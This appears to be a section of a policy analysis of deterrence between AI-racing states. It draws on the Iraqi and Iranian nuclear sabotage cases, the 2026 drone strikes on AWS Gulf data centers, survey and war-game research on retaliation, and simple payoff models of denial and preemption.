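Knowledge survived in all three cases, but it helped most when the state could repeat what it had already done. At Natanz, Iran had a working plant and already knew how to make IR-1 centrifuges. Iraq had scientists but had to develop a different technology, and its program was badly run. Knowing how to build centrifuges has not allowed Iran to replace 22,000 of them quickly.

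Surviving nuclear material can make up for a lot of lost equipment. If Iran can recover its uranium enriched to 60%, it does not need to rebuild its old industry to make a few bombs. The number of broken centrifuges is therefore a poor measure of how long an attack has delayed a weapon, although it is a reasonable guide to how long Iran would need to restore its previous output.

Resolve is harder to measure. Iraq became more determined after the raid, but one case cannot show that attacks usually have this effect. Iran had enriched uranium for years before the 2025 strikes, and it is too early to know whether its leaders have decided to build a weapon. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that attacks may stop a program temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Both happened with Iraq's secret program.

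The attacker's readiness to strike again affects Iran more than it affected Iraq. In autumn 2025, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso wrote in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran could dig out its surviving uranium and equipment and gather them at Pickaxe Mountain, but they would be exposed to attack during the digging and transport, and the site was closely watched. The alternative they described was to build up slowly. Either way, the threat of another attack prolongs the program's recovery.

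A simple calculation shows why the length of exposure matters. If rebuilding takes T months and there is a chance h of another successful attack each month, the chance of finishing is

(1 − h)^T

If a program has a 5% chance of being hit again each month, a project that takes three months has about an 86% chance of finishing first, while one that takes two years has about a 29% chance. Iran has responded by digging, which may lower the monthly risk but makes projects take longer. The risk of being hit again is one reason a state may rebuild its program in a form that is harder to attack, so a second raid may achieve less than the first.

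### What carries over to AI

A trained model is a little like Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, because it stores work that its owner would otherwise have to repeat. Unlike uranium, a model can be backed up. But a frontier model can fall behind within months, while uranium enriched in 2025 will be just as useful for a bomb in 2035.

Large data centers are also harder to hide than enrichment plants. Two hundred centrifuges could fit in a modest hall and would use little electricity, while a frontier training site can use as much power as a city. A state replacing such a site could face a more severe version of Iran's dilemma, because rivals could see the construction and attack before the site opened. Moving a training run to surviving data centers would expose the program for much less time. The closest AI counterpart to a small hidden enrichment plant would be a few thousand chips running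 a model the state had already trained. These chips would be hard to find but could not train the model's successor quickly.

The biggest difference from an AI race is that Iraq and Iran were not competing with their attackers to build the first bomb. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly did too. An Iraqi bomb would have been about as useful to Saddam in 1995 as in 1985. In an AI race, even a temporary slowdown like the one Lindsay attributes to Stuxnet could help an attacker a lot if it was close to a decisive advantage.

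An attack on a national AI program might also strengthen the target's resolve less than the attack on Iraq did, because the leading AI powers are already investing heavily, whereas Iraq had hardly committed to a weapons program. But most American AI development is commercial, and a foreign attack could persuade the government to take it over, protect it and direct more of it toward military uses. Rivals would then face a more threatening program than the one they had damaged.

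Iran's experience gives less reason to hope that threats of sabotage will lead to inspections. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of Iran's estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It has verified none since. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for this confuses the victim with the aggressor. The four Western powers that pressed Iran in November said no technical obstacle prevented inspections. Iran had been limiting access since 2021, so the attacks did not cause all of the secrecy. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. That did not restore access either.

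Inspections are especially valuable after sabotage, when the attacker needs to know whether the program has stopped and the victim may want to show that it has. Iran's case suggests that a victim may also be least willing then to reveal what it has left. MAIM's supporters could answer that they want the threat to produce inspections before anyone carries it out. The June 2026 agreement also shows that a state under attack may make concessions on paper.

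None of these cases shows how long a nuclear-armed state would tolerate repeated attacks on a program it was trying to rebuild. The United States and Israel could threaten to attack Iran again without risking Iranian nuclear retaliation. An attacker that wanted to keep an American or Chinese AI program disabled would face that risk, and might have to settle for the delay caused by one attack.

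## Whether states carry out retaliation in another domain

A country that has lost an AI program to sabotage could still punish the saboteur with missile strikes, cyberattacks or sanctions. How much the threat of such punishment discourages sabotage depends partly on what countries in similar positions have done. Real cases are rare, so researchers have also used surveys and war games to study when people would answer one kind of attack with another.

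### When changing the means helps

Much of the theory comes from the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who study cross-domain deterrence, the use of one kind of threat to discourage another kind of attack. They argue that the tools of force are not interchangeable, and that a tool that helps to win a fight may be poor at deterring one. Troops on a border are a clear warning because the enemy can see them and knows that their government could not easily abandon them. Secret access to an enemy's network gives no warning, though it may be very useful in a war.

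Threatening to retaliate in another domain makes the threat stronger when the victim is badly placed to respond in kind. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider write in the political science publication Good Authority that the United States, for example, might have much more to lose than North Korea in an exchange of cyberattacks because it depends more on computers. They add that a government cannot be sure what its cyberattack will do until it tries. An airstrike reduces both problems. Using another domain also strengthens a threat against a saboteur that has no frontier AI program to attack but does have ports, banks and air bases.

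But retaliating in another domain also makes a threat less clear. Two countries that sabotage each other's training runs can at least compare the damage, but nobody knows how many lost months of AI progress equal a sunken ship. An attacker may therefore not foresee the response, and may see it as a new attack instead of a punishment. Cyberattacks tend to destroy less than other attacks, and War on the Rocks notes that this can make governments think they have less to lose by launching or tolerating them.

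Gartzke and Lindsay describe a further difficulty, the cyber commitment problem. Suppose a government has a secret way to disable an enemy's missiles for a few hours. If it threatens to use this hack, it risks losing its access. To benefit, it has to use the hack and then follow with something else, such as an air raid, before the missiles work again. In this case, combining the two makes attacking more tempting and gives the enemy no warning.

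### How Americans would want to respond

Kreps and Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. Depending on the version, the attackers used hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and the consequences ranged from financial losses to heavy casualties and radioactive fallout. Some versions differed only in the means of attack, so the researchers could see whether the means mattered. The table shows how many people supported airstrikes in retaliation for an attack that killed thousands.

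| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Support for retaliation was 13 percentage points lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar consequences. *Responding to Uncertainty*, which reviews this research, finds no clear explanation for the difference, since people have similar psychological reactions to digital and conventional terrorism. Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202* that many respondents would not even endorse hacking the attacker in return.

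Ruining a training run would kill nobody, so an earlier experiment that compared cyberattacks with and without deaths is more relevant to AI. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das (2017) presented each of 2,000 people with one of 16 versions of a hypothetical Russian cyberattack. In half of them, hackers stole billions of dollars from American bank accounts. In the others, they caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed hundreds or thousands of people. The deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32% but made no difference to support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack in return. Overall, roughly a third of respondents supported airstrikes, while at least three-quarters of each political group supported sanctions.

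The researchers also varied the evidence against Russia. Support for retaliation rose by about 6% when respondents read that both parties accepted the intelligence assessment. Support was about the same whether they read that Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible. Better attribution may therefore strengthen deterrence less than the earlier inequality suggests. It raises the chance that the victim identifies the attacker (a), but the chance that the victim then carries out its threat (w) may depend more on whether its politicians agree about the evidence.

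Other surveys have produced similar results. In an experiment in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52% of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive escalation. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans supported retaliation in kind and became willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increased. An attack that destroyed much of the AI industry could therefore bring demands for harsh retaliation even if nobody died.

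Public opinion is only one influence on a government, and these researchers mostly studied Americans. The Chinese government might care less about public opinion, or might face a public that wanted a harsher response.

### What players did in war games

Officials in war games have been even more reluctant to retaliate. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six games that the Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The enemy carried out large cyberattacks, some with effects on allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. No American team chose to respond to the cyberattacks in any game. The organizers had told the players who was responsible, so doubts about attribution cannot explain their restraint. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

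The teams were also slow to use cyberattacks. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. In the sixth, a leader with a high tolerance for risk ordered cyberattacks early and followed them with a large conventional offensive. A saboteur who relied on the usual pattern could badly misjudge a particular president.

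Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied how cyber weapons affect decisions about nuclear war. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in conflict with an equally powerful neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed it. In the second, the neighbor invaded and considered using nuclear weapons. Some teams had a hack that could probably disable the neighbor's nuclear command system, and some learned that the neighbor had such a hack against theirs.

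| The team has a hack | The enemy has a hack | Teams on nuclear alert, first scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% would be only about six. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what many scholars expected. Most teams that feared a hack held back, and those that had one seemed too confident that it would work. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had a hack and no weakness of their own used it. Across all the groups, 39 of the 43 teams that described plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces intended to use a hack, and 19 of those 39 would have combined it with other means, such as airstrikes. The researchers see this as evidence of the cyber commitment problem.

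The game did not test whether a victim would retaliate for a cyberattack, because the enemy had not yet used its hack. But some teams that feared a hack gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or automated the decision. If a country's nuclear command relied on the same data centers as its AI program, an attempt to sabotage the program might push its leaders toward similar measures.

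### Responses from 2011 to 2025

Iran's response to Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for a country retaliating after covert sabotage of a strategic program. From late 2011 to 2013, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which stopped customers from logging in. A group that claimed responsibility said it was protesting a film that insulted Islam. In 2016, the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians who it said had worked on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It put the cost to the banks at tens of millions of dollars.

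The best public evidence of a motive is a 2013 National Security Agency document, which The Intercept published in 2015. According to the document, intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Those activities would include Stuxnet, but they might also include sanctions and other covert operations. Healey and Jervis (2020) list Stuxnet and the bank attacks as part of a two-decade rise in cyber aggression, though a rising trend cannot show that one attack caused another.

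The link between Stuxnet and the attack on Saudi Aramco is weaker. In August 2012, malware erased data on about 30,000 of the oil company's computers. American officials blamed Iran, but the hackers who claimed responsibility complained about Saudi policy in the region. The NSA document compared the attack with one four months earlier, in which malware erased data in Iran's own oil industry. If Iran was retaliating, it may have been for that attack rather than for Stuxnet. In both cases, the suspected response was another cyberattack, against companies that had nothing to do with Stuxnet.

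Israel provides the best-known case of a government answering hackers with bombs. In May 2019, its military said it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. The strike came during several days of heavy fighting, after Palestinian groups had fired hundreds of rockets and while Israel was bombing many other targets. The case shows that hackers can become targets in a war, but it is poor evidence that a cyberattack alone would bring an airstrike. Hamas also had far less ability to strike back than a nuclear power would.

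A month later, the United States did the reverse, answering a physical attack with a cyberattack. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an airstrike, and American hackers instead attacked a computer system that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. This let the United States respond without killing anyone. On whether such responses deter attacks, Marks quotes the conclusion of Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, who studied cyber conflict for the Cato Institute: "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them."

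In June 2025, Iran responded to American strikes on its nuclear sites by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It used similar means against a different kind of target. Iran gave advance warning, and Trump said that defenders had shot down 13 of the 14 missiles and let the other go because it posed no threat. Satellite images later showed damage to a communications dome. Nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within about a day.

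Iran's restraint may have helped end that round of fighting, but it also gave the United States little reason to fear the next one. Although retaliation had been almost certain, the harm it did, R, was so small that ρR was small too. Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked again. They may have had many reasons, but Iran's response in 2025 had evidently not deterred them.

### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

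The new war began on February 28, 2026, and this time Iran retaliated across the region. On March 1, its drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression systems did further damage.

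Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks forced all three sites offline and disrupted banks and payment companies. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet that lost its own website, found that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial companies were soon working again. Other companies were recovering by moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also moved, and restored its missing data from local copies. The app and contact center of ADCB, a large Emirati bank, were still down at that point.

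Drones hit the Bahrain operation again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike was in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle.

Accounts of the Oracle attack differ. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, say an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, and Iran then announced its list. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) places the list before the Oracle attack and reports only that the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have targeted an Oracle site. The order matters a little because an attack that follows a public threat makes the next threat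 easier to believe.

The repairs took much longer than the customers' moves:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS said |
|---|---|
| Early March | Recovery would be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations in both countries would take several months |
| September 15 | It could not restore access to its Bahrain operation or to one of its three zones in the UAE |

In April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that AWS had also stopped billing customers in the affected regions. In September, 198 days after the first attack, AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months", according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore'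 Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. If METR's trend held, a rival's AI models would become able to handle tasks about three and a half times as long over those 198 days.

Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that some customers lost data permanently. AWS divides each region into zones, so that a fire or power failure in one should leave the others running. This works well against accidents, but an enemy can hit several zones in the same region, and CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that redundancy within a region then has limits. Customers with copies in another region could recover. An AI company that kept all its backups around one city would be exposed to the same kind of loss.

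### Why Iran chose them and what it achieved

The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Iran's state media made a similar claim about the Bahrain site, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

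Vogt and Kollars think data centers make attractive targets for retaliation because they are large, expensive and impossible to move, and because many other organizations depend on them. Data centers are also cheap to attack. Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy (Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*). Before the war, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warned that Iran and its allies, which had targeted oil facilities in the Gulf, could also target data centers.

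However, the attacks did not disable a frontier AI program. According to Latitude Media, the first strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centers, and all three were older-generation cloud sites. The huge AI campuses American companies had announced for the region, including the five-gigawatt Stargate UAE, were still under construction. The outages are good evidence of how long a bombed data center takes to repair, but little evidence of how a country would react to losing its main training site.

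Iran published its list of companies after the fighting had begun, so the threat to data centers could not have influenced the original decision to attack. It might have discouraged later attacks, but American strikes resumed in July after a pause. The United States was already bombing Iran when the data centers were attacked, so its response to those attacks can't be separated from the rest of the war. In peacetime, the president would have had to decide whether damage to an American company's property in two foreign countries was worth a war.

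Investors seemed fairly calm. A week after the first strikes, the investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff acknowledged that the region now carried a "risk premium". By September, the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The attacks were a serious loss for Amazon's customers in the Gulf, but a small one for Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other investments that year. Damaging three cloud sites was unlikely to make the United States regret the war, if that was Iran's aim.

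A frontier AI campus in the Gulf would be a more valuable target. Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centers are at home, where only a very aggressive enemy would attack them. If American companies trained their best models in Abu Dhabi, a rival could damage the American AI program without bombing the United States, and might reasonably expect a milder response than if it attacked Texas. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

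### What a saboteur could expect

Judging by past cases, states are very unlikely to retaliate militarily for covert sabotage that kills nobody. In the earlier example of a three-month delay worth 30 to the saboteur, only an expected punishment of more than 20 would have stopped the attack, and the threat of a cyberattack in return provided 8. Iran's apparent response to Stuxnet was a cyberattack of this kind. It came more than a year after the worm became public, was carried out by hackers whom the government could disown, and did the United States very little harm.

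An open attack is much more likely to bring retaliation. Iran responded to American bombing in 2025 and 2026, although it was far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. A state that bombed an American or Chinese data center would have to expect some response. If ρ were 0.9, a punishment of about 22 would be enough to deter the attack in the example, although a state willing to use missiles would presumably expect to gain more than 30.

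R is harder to predict. In 2025, Iran fired a few missiles at one base after giving a warning. In 2026, it attacked military bases, energy facilities and data centers in several countries. An estimate based on the 2025 response would have been far too low. Iran's situation had changed, because the 2026 attack on Iran had also targeted its senior leaders. A government that saw the loss of its AI program as a threat to its survival might also respond more violently than its past behavior suggested.

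The record probably makes threats look less effective than they are, since it leaves out most cases in which they worked. If China has considered sabotaging an American AI laboratory and decided the likely retaliation was too dangerous, people outside its government may never find out. The record also comes largely from conflicts involving Iran, and a nuclear-armed victim could threaten much more severe retaliation.

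The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, so there is no direct evidence about the most important pair of countries. Studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, but *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state in a crisis might discover foreign hackers in its networks, mistake spying for preparations to attack, and use force first. Spies and saboteurs would enter an AI laboratory in much the same way, so its owners could easily mistake spying for preparations for sabotage.

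In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. A government could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious failure before retaliating, but a simple denial would provide almost no evidence of innocence. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 51% chance that its rival sabotaged a training run, as in the earlier example. If an innocent government would always deny sabotage and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial lowers the probability only to about 50%.

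Evidence of innocence would help much more. If an innocent government could produce convincing evidence 40% of the time, and a guilty one could fake it 5% of the time, receiving it would lower the probability of guilt to about 12%. But the most convincing evidence might reveal what the rival's spies had been doing in the victim's networks, which few governments would want to share.

The channel could also make retaliation safer. Iran's warning before the attack on Al Udeid helped keep people out of danger and showed that the response was limited. The United States or China could use a direct channel to say which attack it was answering and that it planned to go no further. That might make leaders more willing to carry out a threat, which would raise w, but limiting the retaliation would also lower R. If w rose from 10% to 40% while R fell from 100 to 40, the expected punishment for an attacker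 certain to be identified would rise from 10 to 16. If R fell to 20 instead, the expected punishment would drop to 8, making sabotage slightly more attractive than it was without the channel.

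## Whether deterrence by denial is stable without a guarantee of retaliation

States have seldom used military force to punish covert sabotage, and a victim that tries to sabotage its attacker's AI program in return may fail or target the wrong country. A state that cannot count on retaliation has to rely on denial. One form, denial by resilience, discourages sabotage by making a program hard to disable, and it can keep the peace without retaliation if attacks nearly always fail. In another, denial by sabotage, rivals discourage a bid for dominance by threatening to disable the program behind it. This can keep the peace without retaliation only if the saboteur does not go on to win the race itself.

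### Why strategists prefer denial

Freedman explains in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that Cold War strategists turned to denial partly because they doubted that a threat of punishment would be believed. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, but using them would have put American cities at risk, so Soviet leaders might not have believed the promise. They had less reason to doubt that soldiers already in their way would fight.

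Mazarr's chapter in the same volume, *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies consider denial inherently more reliable than punishment. It quotes Snyder, who wrote in 1959 that forces able to defend a threatened area were "the surest sign we can make to the enemy" that the area mattered. *Beyond deterrence* gives further reasons: denial works even if the defender cannot tell who attacked, the defender can demonstrate its strength in exercises, and the defender has more options left if deterrence fails.

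These arguments fit resilience well but denial by sabotage much less well. Spare data centers and clean backups limit the damage from an attack without anyone having to decide to use force. An invader runs into the defending troops whatever their government then decides, but a government that wants to stop a bid for AI dominance has to choose to attack a program that may belong to a nuclear power. The state making the bid can doubt that it will, just as it could doubt a threat of punishment. The saboteur also cannot demonstrate its secret access in an exercise without losing it. The main advantage that sabotage retains is that deterrence does not depend on attribution.

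Denial also has to be very likely to work. According to Sea Power Centre (2025), a research body of the Australian navy, the original 1960 definition required the ability to deny an opponent "any gains from the move which is to be deterred". Abecassis similarly warned in his essay for MIRI that denial may be too weak unless it can "all but guarantee" that the act will fail.

The more an attacker stands to gain, the more certain failure must be to deter the attack. If the attacker loses 2 whether or not the attack succeeds and gains 10 if it does, attacking stops being worthwhile once failure is more than 80% likely. If success would bring 100, the threshold is 98%, and if it would bring 1,000, the threshold is 99.8%. The same arithmetic applies to a bid for dominance that rivals hope to stop. The enormous stakes that MAIM's supporters describe make it harder to deter either one by denial.

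Freedman recalls an argument from NATO's debates that a purely conventional defense would be expensive, and that the Soviet Union might be tempted to test it if there were no nuclear threat behind it. Mueller's warning about cheap attacks on AI programs raises the same problem.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Denial also has to keep working as the balance of power changes. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why states fight when war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason they may not reach a settlement is that nobody can force them to keep it.

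A state that is about to become much stronger could promise not to exploit its new strength, but once it had that strength it would have reason to demand more. The weakening state might therefore attack now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later, even if it understood its rival perfectly and never expected the rival to attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that the promise was unenforceable. Fearon does not think this problem caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

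The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this theory to superintelligence. It argues that states' inability to make binding promises contributes to a significant risk of preemptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be. In a simple version with two patient states, war destroys a share w of whatever they are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. The other state prefers to fight now if

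Δ(1 − w) > w

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, an increase of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy half, no increase is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot grow by more than 100 points. Nuclear weapons push the share destroyed well above half, which helps to explain why nuclear powers have tolerated large shifts in power without attacking.

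Covert sabotage is at the other extreme. If it destroyed only 1% of what was at stake, an increase of just over one percentage point would justify it. This comparison is rough, because the wars in Powell's model settle the dispute permanently and sabotage may only postpone it. But it suggests that a state that can attack without destroying much might do so in response to a modest shift in power.

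The theory implies that denial by sabotage works only if the ability to sabotage lasts. A rival that expects to lose this ability soon has a reason to attack early, as in the earlier example of country A's protected sites. New training methods that no longer needed huge data centers could have the same effect. Barnett and Scher note that states can increase both their ability to sabotage and their view into each other's projects. Each government would have to keep doing this as the technology changed.

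According to Powell, a state may also choose to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Resilience could create this problem because duplicate data centers and idle chips are a permanent expense. A government that grew tired of paying for them might consider whether one large attack on its rival would be cheaper.

### A model of two rivals

A simple game with invented payoffs can show how the effects of likely and assured retaliation for sabotage differ. In the game, two equally advanced countries can each sabotage the other's AI program or hold back.

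| What happens | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| One sabotages the other and races on, with no answer | +10 | −10 |
| One sabotages the other, and the victim answers in kind | −4 | −4 |

Let s be the chance that the victim answers in kind. The attacker's expected payoff is then

10(1 − s) − 4s = 10 − 14s

Sabotage is worthwhile if s is below about 0.71. Because sabotage is hard to detect and trace, the real value could easily be below that. But if s is 0.8, sabotage has an expected payoff of −1.2, so neither country would attack a rival that it trusted to hold back.

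Now suppose a country thinks there is a chance p that its rival will attack if it holds back. Being attacked costs it 10 if it cannot answer and 4 if it can, so the expected payoff of holding back is

−p(10 − 6s)

With s at 0.8, the expected payoff from holding back is −5.2p. Once p is more than about 0.23, this is worse than the −1.2 the country would expect from attacking first, so it would attack even though it expected a loss from doing so.

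| Chance that the victim answers | Fear of attack at which striking first becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 75% | 9% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 100% | No fear short of certainty is enough |

If retaliation is certain, attacking yields −4 and holding back yields −4p, so holding back is better for every p below 1. A government could be almost sure that an attack was coming and still gain nothing by going first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish between predatory attacks, made for gain, and preemptive attacks, made out of fear. In this model, likely retaliation is enough to prevent predatory attacks, but only assured retaliation reliably prevents preemptive ones.

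### Where the fear comes from

The model takes p as given, but a government's fear of its rival depends partly on how much the rival fears it. Schelling analyzed this multiplying fear in 1958, and the thresholds in the table show how it could work.

Suppose neither government knows how likely the other thinks retaliation is. Each sees a 10% chance that the other's leaders put it at 70%, a 20% chance that they put it at 75%, a 30% chance of 80%, and a 40% chance of 90%. Leaders who put it at 70% would attack without provocation, so everyone faces at least a 10% risk of attack. Leaders who put it at 75% would strike first if the risk of attack exceeded 9%, so they would attack too, raising the risk to 30%. Leaders who put it at 80% have a threshold of 23%, so they would also attack, raising the risk to 60%. At that level, even leaders who put retaliation at 90% would rather strike first.

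If the first group had made up only 8% of the possibilities, the process would never have started. It also would not have affected leaders who were certain of an answer.

Scholars disagree about whether rational governments can end up at war only because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. Fearon cites a 1989 article in which Powell argued that they cannot. Fearon also thinks that if both states wanted to hold back, they should be able to solve the problem by talking.

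In *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel are less optimistic, because governments have different information about the situation they face. In their model, more weapons always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information, but can make peace either easier or harder to sustain if they don't.

Stability also depends on the means of attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that each side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does both sides little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Covert sabotage of an AI program might meet both conditions. Missile strikes between nuclear powers would do much more harm, so each government would have more reason to back down if it expected the other to attack.

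### Resilience without retaliation

Now suppose that nobody ever answers sabotage, but both programs are hard to disable. Each attack costs the attacker 2 and fails with probability d. An unprovoked attack is worthwhile only if

10(1 − d) > 2

so a d above 0.8 is enough to deter it. Clean backups and a second site might achieve this against a small attack, though tampering that nobody notices for months would be much harder to defeat.

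Striking first would not protect a country that fears sabotage if its attack left the rival's hackers and spies unharmed, because the rival could still carry out any attack it intended.

It does make a difference if a successful attack also removes the victim's means of attack. This could happen if a country ran its AI hackers in the same data centers as the rest of its program and had no copies elsewhere. Let q be the chance that the rival would otherwise attack and succeed. Striking first is then the better choice if

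10(1 − d)(1 + q) > 2

If both programs are equally well protected, q is at most 1 − d. Even a government certain it would be attacked would then hold back as long as d was above about 0.83, only slightly more than the 0.8 needed when it has no fear of attack. But with retaliation at s = 0.8, a perceived 23% chance of attack was enough to make striking first worthwhile. Good protection can therefore be more stable than likely retaliation, because it reduces both the gain from attacking and the risk of waiting.

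A country that fears attack is more dangerous if it has no protection of its own. If it were certain that its rival would attack and succeed, q would be 1, and the rival's program would need a d above 0.9 to deter it. Each country therefore benefits a little from the other's backups.

Higher stakes change this result a lot. Suppose a government puts the harm from losing the race at 1,000 instead of 10, and sees a 10% chance that its rival will successfully attack. It would strike first unless its own attack was more than 98% likely to fail. If a government expects defeat to mean subjugation, resilience alone cannot stop it from striking first unless the protection is close to perfect.

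### Programs with partial protection

Most programs will have some protection and some prospect of retaliation, and the two can interfere with each other. A country that protects its own program also makes it harder for any country it sabotages to retaliate in kind.

Suppose a victim tries to retaliate against 80% of successful attacks, but each attempt is as likely to fail as the original attack was. The attacker loses 2 from every attack, whether or not it succeeds, and the victim does not retaliate against failed ones.

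| Chance that any attack fails | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3.2 |
| 25% | −0.8 |
| 50% | +0.2 |
| 75% | −0.2 |
| 90% | −1.1 |

Fear of retaliation deters sabotage when there is no protection, and the likely failure of an attack deters it when protection is very good. Attacking is worthwhile when protection is between about 41% and 70%, because protection at those levels weakens retaliation but is not yet strong enough to deter attacks on its own.

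The gain from sabotage at intermediate levels of protection is small, and a small deterrent would remove it. If victims tried to retaliate at least 90% of the time, sabotage would not be worthwhile at any level of protection. An expected penalty of 0.25 from sanctions or some other response outside AI would also be enough. This supports Mazarr's combination of resilience with an ability to retaliate with many different tools, particularly while both countries are still building their protection.

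A larger penalty could greatly reduce the engineering needed for denial. If nobody retaliated in kind but each attack carried an expected penalty of 3 from sanctions, the total cost to the attacker would be 5. A d of just over 0.5 would then deter an unprovoked attack, compared with 0.8 without the penalty.

### The assumptions that matter most

The result depends heavily on how much mutual sabotage harms each side. With a payoff of −4 each, the chance of retaliation must exceed 71% to deter an unprovoked attack. With a payoff of −1 each, it must exceed 91%. If mutual sabotage left both sides no worse off than before, no probability below 100% would be enough. Two evenly matched rivals that care only about who is ahead are close to this last case, because equal delays don't change their relative positions.

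The value of winning matters just as much. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so a head start of a few months might be worth much less than 10. If it were worth 3, an answer with a 43% chance would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that winning is worth as much as governments suppose. In one of its illustrative tables, a country that races alone gets 3, the same as if both countries hold back, so it has no reason to race if it trusts its rival to hold back. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1. With these payoffs, any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. The paper looks to deterrence and cooperation to change that.

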